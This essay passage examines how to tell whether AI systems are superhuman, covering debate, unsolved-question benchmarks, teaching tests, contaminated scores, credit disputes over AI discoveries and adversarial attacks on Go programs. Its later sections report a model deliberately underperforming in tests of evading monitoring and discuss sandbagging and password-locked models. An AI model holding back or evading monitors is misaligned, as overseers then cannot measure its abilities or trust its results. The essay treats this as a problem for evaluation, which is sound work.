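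The specialists must also be right when they rule out an answer, which is a lot to ask if the system is better than they are. If they wrongly rule out the correct answer in 2% of cases, a perfect system will still choose it in those cases, and its estimated accuracy will be only 94%.

Ruling out one option also conveys less than giving the answer, so the judge needs more cases. To match the precision of n cases with known answers, the judge needs

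n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

which is about 3.4 times as many for four options and 85% accuracy. From 100 cases, an estimate of 85% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

A judge could score the best human doctors against the same marks and see who does better. But this only works for questions with a list of options, one of which is right, and a government choosing an energy policy has no such list.

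### Questions that nobody has answered

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *UQ*, a collection of 500 unsolved questions that real people wanted answered. They started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and kept those that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. They then used AI models and human reviewers to discard any that were vague, easy or a matter of opinion. The remaining questions range from mathematics to identifying a half-remembered science fiction novel.

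Since there is no answer key, Nie and colleagues screen the answers in layers. AI models check an answer's facts and logic, and whether it responds to the question. The models judge each answer repeatedly, and the strictest versions of the screening require all the judgements to agree. Answers that pass go to human experts on a public website. When the collection appeared, the best model passed the automatic screening on 15% of the questions, and human reviewers had confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

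Passing the screen is weak evidence by itself, because correct answers to such questions are rare. Suppose 3% of a model's answers are right, and the screen passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, 24 right ones and 97 wrong ones would pass, so only a fifth of those that passed would be right. If answers had to pass three independent screens with the same error rates, about 15 right ones and one wrong one would get through. But if the screens were copies of one model that made the same mistakes, the second and third would not remove any more wrong answers.

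Even a confirmed answer to an open question doesn't by itself show that a system is superhuman, because a question can stay open for years when the few people who could answer it never saw it. A judge would have to pay good specialists to try the same questions before calling the system superhuman at them.

### Setting AI systems against each other

If an answer is too complicated for a person to judge, a second AI system could look for its flaws. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a formal debate in which two systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which one wins. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

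This could help a weak judge. For example, suppose one system claims that a plan with 1,024 items costs $14 billion, and the other disagrees. The judge has no time to add up the items.

1. The first system must give a total for each half of the list, and the two totals must add up to $14 billion.
2. If the overall figure is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and the second system picks it.
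3. They divide that half again, and so on.
4. After ten rounds one item is left, and the judge looks up its price.

The judge has checked one price instead of 1,024. In theory, debate could settle the same questions as Shamir's interactive proofs if both sides play perfectly.

Most real arguments don't divide up so neatly. Beth Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but can't point to the faulty step. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody finds a mistake, the dishonest side wins, but rejecting them all would also defeat long arguments that are correct. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues proposed a version in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the bad one. Their proof that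 the honest side wins assumes that small errors in those estimates don't change the conclusion much, and many arguments about strategy may not meet that condition.

Experiments with human judges have had mixed but mostly encouraging results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written arguments for both sides didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they had no time to read properly. Longer exchanges worked better. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories the judges hadn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In a similar test by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), language models debated, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

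The judges in the last two experiments lacked information rather than ability, and the debaters could supply it with quotations from the story that the judges could rely on. A superhuman strategist might have the same facts as everybody else but reason better, and quotations can't settle whether reasoning is sound. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested this difference in 2024, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate clearly helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but the benefit was much less consistent when the judge had all the information.

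In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people with differing prior beliefs judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing from either one AI adviser or two that disagreed. Debate between two advisers improved their accuracy by 4–10%. It helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics, so prior beliefs still affected the verdicts.

An AI critic can also help without a full debate. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model trained to criticise code found more bugs than human reviewers did, but the model also flagged problems that didn't exist. People working with the model made fewer false reports than the model alone. The judge therefore still had to sort real flaws from invented ones, which gets harder as the work further exceeds the judge's own ability.

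### From tasks with answers to tasks without

All these experiments needed questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. Anyone who uses the methods on a thirty-year energy plan assumes they work there too. People make the same assumption when they trust a system's strategic advice because its short-term forecasts have been good.

The assumption can be tested to some extent. A judge can set aside the hardest questions that have known answers, predict from the easier ones how well the system will do on them, and compare the prediction with the result. Suppose a system's forecasts are right 90% of the time one month ahead, 84% at six months and 79% at a year, and the judge predicts 74% for two years. If the system gets 73%, there is some reason to trust a prediction for four years, but not if it gets 55%. Nie and colleagues did something similar with their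 automatic screening. They developed it on difficult exam questions with known answers, and it also worked on a separate set of answered questions from Stack Exchange.

A model's record on tasks people can check may be a poor guide to its answers on tasks they can't, because the training may differ. Developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but for strategy they often have to reward answers that people or other AI models approve of. The model may therefore have learned to give correct answers in mathematics but only convincing ones in strategy, and nobody could tell this from its record in mathematics. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more easily a model can exploit it.

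A judge can partly check an answer by asking for predictions that can be tested early. An energy plan, for example, implies forecasts of next year's demand, the price of batteries in three years and the time it takes to build a power line. If the planner gets these right more often than the best human planners, its forecasts for later years deserve more trust. Its record still doesn't show whether it has weighed costs and risks as the public would want, because later events can't confirm that.

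The system could also choose the questions. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI*, a blog post from early 2026, suggests asking an AI to write an exam that no human expert can pass but whose answers anyone can verify once they see them. Its author tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Both mostly wrote questions that required guessing information only the model had, such as the rule behind a list of words, and Claude then found that its own list broke the rule. The author then required the AI to be able to solve the exam without its answer key. By the end of the year, AI systems had met the spirit of the challenge by proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Those results are strong evidence of ability in mathematics, but how much they show about ability in other fields is an open question.

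### Learning from the system

A judge can also test what a system knows by having it teach. If its pupils get better at tasks that somebody else scores, the system probably knew something they didn't. The judge doesn't need to understand the lesson, only to measure the pupils' performance before and after it.

In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games. They first searched the program's network for concepts, in the form of patterns of activity that went with choosing one line of play over another. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that appeared to play a bigger part in AlphaZero's games than in human ones.

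Four top grandmasters then worked on puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. Some of AlphaZero's moves went against principles that strong players normally follow, so the grandmasters probably wouldn't have found them by playing as usual.

This is promising but limited evidence. Only four grandmasters took part, and no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The grandmasters were also scored against AlphaZero's own choices, so they had learned to predict what AlphaZero would do. That is valuable in chess because AlphaZero's results against other players show that its choices are good. In a field with no such results, people could become very good at predicting a system's wrong answers.

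For strategy or policy, the test would therefore need a separate score. Suppose a judge randomly assigns experienced forecasters to study with either the AI system or the best human teachers, then asks both groups to forecast events over the following year. If the AI's pupils had Brier scores 0.02 better on average, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, a test with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI couldn't take part in the final test, so its pupils would have to rely on what they had learned.

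A failure to teach people would be hard to interpret, because a system may be able to do things that it can't explain or that people can't learn in the time available. A chess engine, for example, calculates millions of positions, which people can't learn to do. Teaching can reveal only the abilities that people can learn, so it may miss the ones that put a system furthest beyond them.

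## How the verdict goes wrong

A test of superhuman ability can produce a false positive, where a system appears to have an ability it lacks, or a false negative, where the test misses an ability the system has. People usually discover a false positive when they repeat the test on new questions or learn how the system got its result. They discover a false negative when a later tester gets better results from the same system, or when an answer that experts rejected turns out to be right. False negatives are easier to overlook because people seldom keep testing a system that has failed.

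### Scores that flatter a system

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training. Suppose the best humans score 70% on a test. A model can solve only 60% of such problems, but it has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions. Its expected score is

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

so it looks slightly superhuman. On new questions it would drop back to 60%.

The physicist Suvrat Raju tried to rule out memorised answers by asking colleagues for problems they had solved but never published. Each would take a leading physicist about a day. According to Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, once the physicists had corrected their own mistakes, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that score. To show that Astra is better than the best physicists, not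 just cheaper, Raju would also need physicists' scores on one another's problems.

A system can also exploit a gap between what a test measures and what the judge wants to know, as Weco's agents did when they wrote code that was fast only in the speed test. Such gaps can be innocent. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a statement dated 25 November, reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. If the committee had accepted OpenAI's version, it would have reached the same verdict without good grounds.

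Companies also choose which results to announce. If a model tries 1,000 open problems and solves ten, its owner can publish only those ten solutions. All ten may be correct, but readers who don't know about the other 990 problems will expect too much of the model on the next one.

Counting the best of several attempts has a similar effect. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that a leading model scored 94.4% on a corrected physics benchmark that counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. A model with an even chance of solving each problem on each attempt would do about as well, since 1 − (1/2)⁴ is about 94%. Allowing four attempts is fair if the user can tell which answer is right, for example by running a program. A user who can't tell has to pick one, and with that model would be right about half the time.

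### Mistakes in fluent work

Everyone who reads a long, well-written argument can miss an error in it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI tool for reviewing proofs without a formal proof checker. The tool found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), but the main conclusions survived revision, so the false positives here concerned the written proofs.

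In another case, a mathematician, Q. Tang, used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof of a 2022 conjecture, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed it, and ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times without finding a problem, but OSVerify found a second error that again invalidated the proof.

The three clean reviews were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the writer and the reviewers all came from the same company and probably shared some blind spots.

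### Human work behind the result

A correct result can still give a false impression of the system when people did more of the work than the announcement suggests. Anthropic's enzyme discovery is the hardest recent case to judge.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. About 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed 3,500 candidates down to 20. One agent then found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction.

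Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same systems for four years. He had also shared unpublished drafts and analyses with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists couldn't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that the company acknowledged the enzyme was already known and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre said his team had found the pattern too, more than a year earlier.

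There are three main explanations, and each implies something different about Claude:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found the system independently | Anthropic's denial; research groups often converge on the same result | Claude can do this kind of discovery, but a person did it first |
| Mestre's work reached the model through training | He had shared it with Claude, and the overlap is close | Claude may have recalled part of the answer |
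| Anthropic's scientists steered the search | They supplied five example enzymes and didn't publish their exact prompts | Some of the credit belongs to the scientists |

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre considers steering more plausible than leaked training data, and that he doesn't allege Anthropic deliberately took his work. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes another biologist, Seth Shipman, saying that many in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic's scientists could therefore have heard of them without seeing anyone's chats, though there is no evidence that they had.

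Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing its prompts and repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his findings. Even the most favourable explanation wouldn't show that Claude is better than the best biologists at discovery. It might show that Claude is faster, since such an analysis could take a scientist weeks or months. But 950 agents working for 21 hours add up to nearly 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. Nobody yet knows what the system does, so its importance is uncertain.

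The Yang–Mills committee (Douglas and colleagues) reached a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told the Economist, in an article that Mint reprinted, that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the main obstacle was the amount of difficult work rather than a missing idea. The proof is still evidence that AI can do a very large amount of such work, but it is weaker evidence that AI can make the first progress on a problem.

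Two of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August raised the same issue. Its press release said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but one of the proofs, about packing balls in high-dimensional spaces, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Another combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that Miller called this effectively plagiarism, and that OpenAI later corrected the release.

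Influence is harder to establish when the earlier work is unpublished. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on related problems with help from Claude and Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress, while OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Alpöge thought OpenAI's proof looked more like a different one that he and Buckmaster had. Both sides could be telling the truth, because a company can learn where ten thousand agents are worth using from a rumour that somebody is close to a solution, even if the rumour contains no mathematics.

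A week before a group of mathematicians posted *Proof of the Penrose Conjecture for Maximally Parameterized Initial Data Sets* (2026), an OpenAI paper claimed to complete their programme. The mathematicians had already circulated private notes. They don't know whether the notes influenced OpenAI and write that "under current practices we cannot know".

### Champions with a weakness

A system can beat the best humans fairly and still lose to a much weaker opponent that exploits a flaw in its play. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat the Go program KataGo in 14 of 15 games. Researchers had trained another program solely to defeat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version, but played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

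KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of the kind that had fooled it. Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine, tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The second defence repeatedly trained the program against new attackers, and the third replaced its network with a different type. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the trick of encircling stones.

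Treating KataGo as unbeatable would be a false positive. That hardly matters to a Go player, but a similar mistake would matter to a bank that uses AI to detect fraud, because fraudsters search full-time for weaknesses in its system.

### Ability that testers overlook

Good elicitation gives a system suitable instructions, tools and time. With poor elicitation, testers may measure the test conditions more than the system's ability. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts will usually fail if it gets only one, but in 20 independent attempts it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and a proof checker could pick out the correct answer. A tester who allowed only one attempt would miss most of what the model could do for a mathematician.

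Safeguards can also make a model look weaker than it is. Those on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to another model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 handled 95% of cases itself, according to a company figure reported in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Suppose the stronger model would score 90% on a test and the weaker one 50%. Rerouting 5% of the questions would lower the score only to 88%, but in a sensitive subject the safeguards might reroute 80%, and the score would fall to 58%.

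A tester who knows about rerouting can allow for it, but covert limits on a model's abilities could distort the verdict without the tester noticing. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew such limits on Fable 5 in June 2026, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

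Judges may also reject a correct answer because it looks strange. In March 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone further from the edge than a professional normally would at that stage. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person choosing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move as creative.

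Two games later, after an unexpected play by Lee, AlphaGo again made moves that looked wrong. This time they were mistakes, and it lost. Strangeness is therefore weak evidence that a decision is either good or bad. Go players can find out by finishing the game, but a doctor who rejects a strange prescription never sees how it would have worked.

People can also miss superhuman ability by changing the standard after a system meets it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that people once regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect but reclassified it once machines had mastered it. They also cite a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra matched people on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games.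 Researchers can reasonably respond with a harder test, provided they don't disregard the old result.

Some disputes about credit involve this kind of shift. Scientific American attributes OpenAI's August results to superhuman patience in assembling existing ideas rather than any profound leap. That is a fair objection if the claim was about originality. But if the claim was that Astra could solve problems specialists had left open, solving them through patience still counts.

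### Systems that hold back

A system may also do less than it can. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model sometimes avoided detection by deliberately underperforming in tests of its ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. They show that Astra can hold back when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted.

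A model might also hold back, without saying so, on work that its training taught it to avoid. Suppose it completes 30% of coding tasks described as ordinary software work, but only 20% of matched tasks described as research on cyberattacks. A tester who saw only the second set would underestimate the model's success rate by a third. The model might be able to do better than 30%, because it might have held back on both sets.

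### Why a failure proves less than a success

A test can establish a minimum for a system's ability, but not a maximum. A system that proves a theorem without help may also be able to prove much harder ones. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had the wrong tools, too little time or a reason to hold back.

Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, makes the difference precise. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is superhuman at a task. A superhuman system passes the test 90% of the time, and one that isn't superhuman passes 20% of the time. If the system fails, the probability that it is superhuman becomes

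(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 1.4%

Among 1,000 such systems, 100 would be superhuman, and 10 of those would fail. So would 720 of the other 900, which means that only 10 of the 730 systems that failed would be superhuman.

Now suppose a superhuman system would fail deliberately half the time. Of the 100 superhuman systems, 50 would fail deliberately and 5 of the rest would fail anyway. The probability that a system is superhuman, given that it failed, is then 55/775, or about 7%. The judge started at 10%, so they learn very little from the failure.

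The chance that an ordinary system passes matters too. The table shows what happens if a stricter test cuts it from 20% to 1%.

| Superhuman system holds back | Ordinary system passes | Probability superhuman after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Half the time | 20% | 20% | 7.1% |
| Never | 1% | 91% | 1.1% |
| Half the time | 1% | 83% | 5.8% |

The stricter test makes a pass far more convincing, even if some systems hold back, but it barely changes what the judge can conclude from a failure. To learn more from failures, the judge has to make it less likely that a system holds back or that the test fails to bring out its full ability.

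This asymmetry concerns what a system can do at its best. A hospital also needs to know how often the system fails in ordinary use, and for that purpose failures are as informative as successes.

### Precautions against both errors

The most useful precaution against false positives is to decide how the test will work before seeing any results. An independent tester can write new problems, keep them off AI companies' servers, and record in advance how many problems and attempts will count. The tester should then report every attempt, including failures. People trying to break the system should also test it, since ordinary opponents never found the weakness in the Go program KataGo.

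Better records would help settle disputes about credit. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how the mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of one paper as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. Labelling takes time, and it can't reveal what a model absorbed in training. Checking that would require a company to let an outside investigator search its training data and internal messages for the earlier work. Douglas and colleagues favour a short, fixed delay before release, so that a result can appear with an account of what it establishes.

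Testers can guard against false negatives by varying the instructions, tools and budget, and by asking for a version without rerouting or hidden limits. They can also present the same task for different stated purposes and treat any gap between the scores as a warning. A score far below chance is another sign of holding back. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and the chance of getting five or fewer is less than one in a million. A model that scored five could therefore almost certainly have answered many of the questions correctly.

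If experts reject an answer, they can ask the system to defend it before they record a failure. Raju's team showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra instead pointed out errors in the human work, and the physicists could check those.

Some of these precautions conflict, because giving a system more attempts also gives it more chances to pass by luck. An ordinary system with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A tester can use many attempts to find the best set-up, then keep it fixed and count only the results on new problems.

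Training can also draw out hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made models perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good solutions often restored full performance without the password. If such training reduced how often a system holds back from half the time to a tenth of the time, a failure in the earlier example would lower the probability from 10% to 2.6% instead of 7.1%.

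However, people have no superhuman solutions to train the system on. Testers could instead reward correct answers, which Greenblatt and colleagues found often worked too, but they would need something such as a proof checker to recognise those answers. Neither method would show whether the system was doing its best on a thirty-year energy plan.
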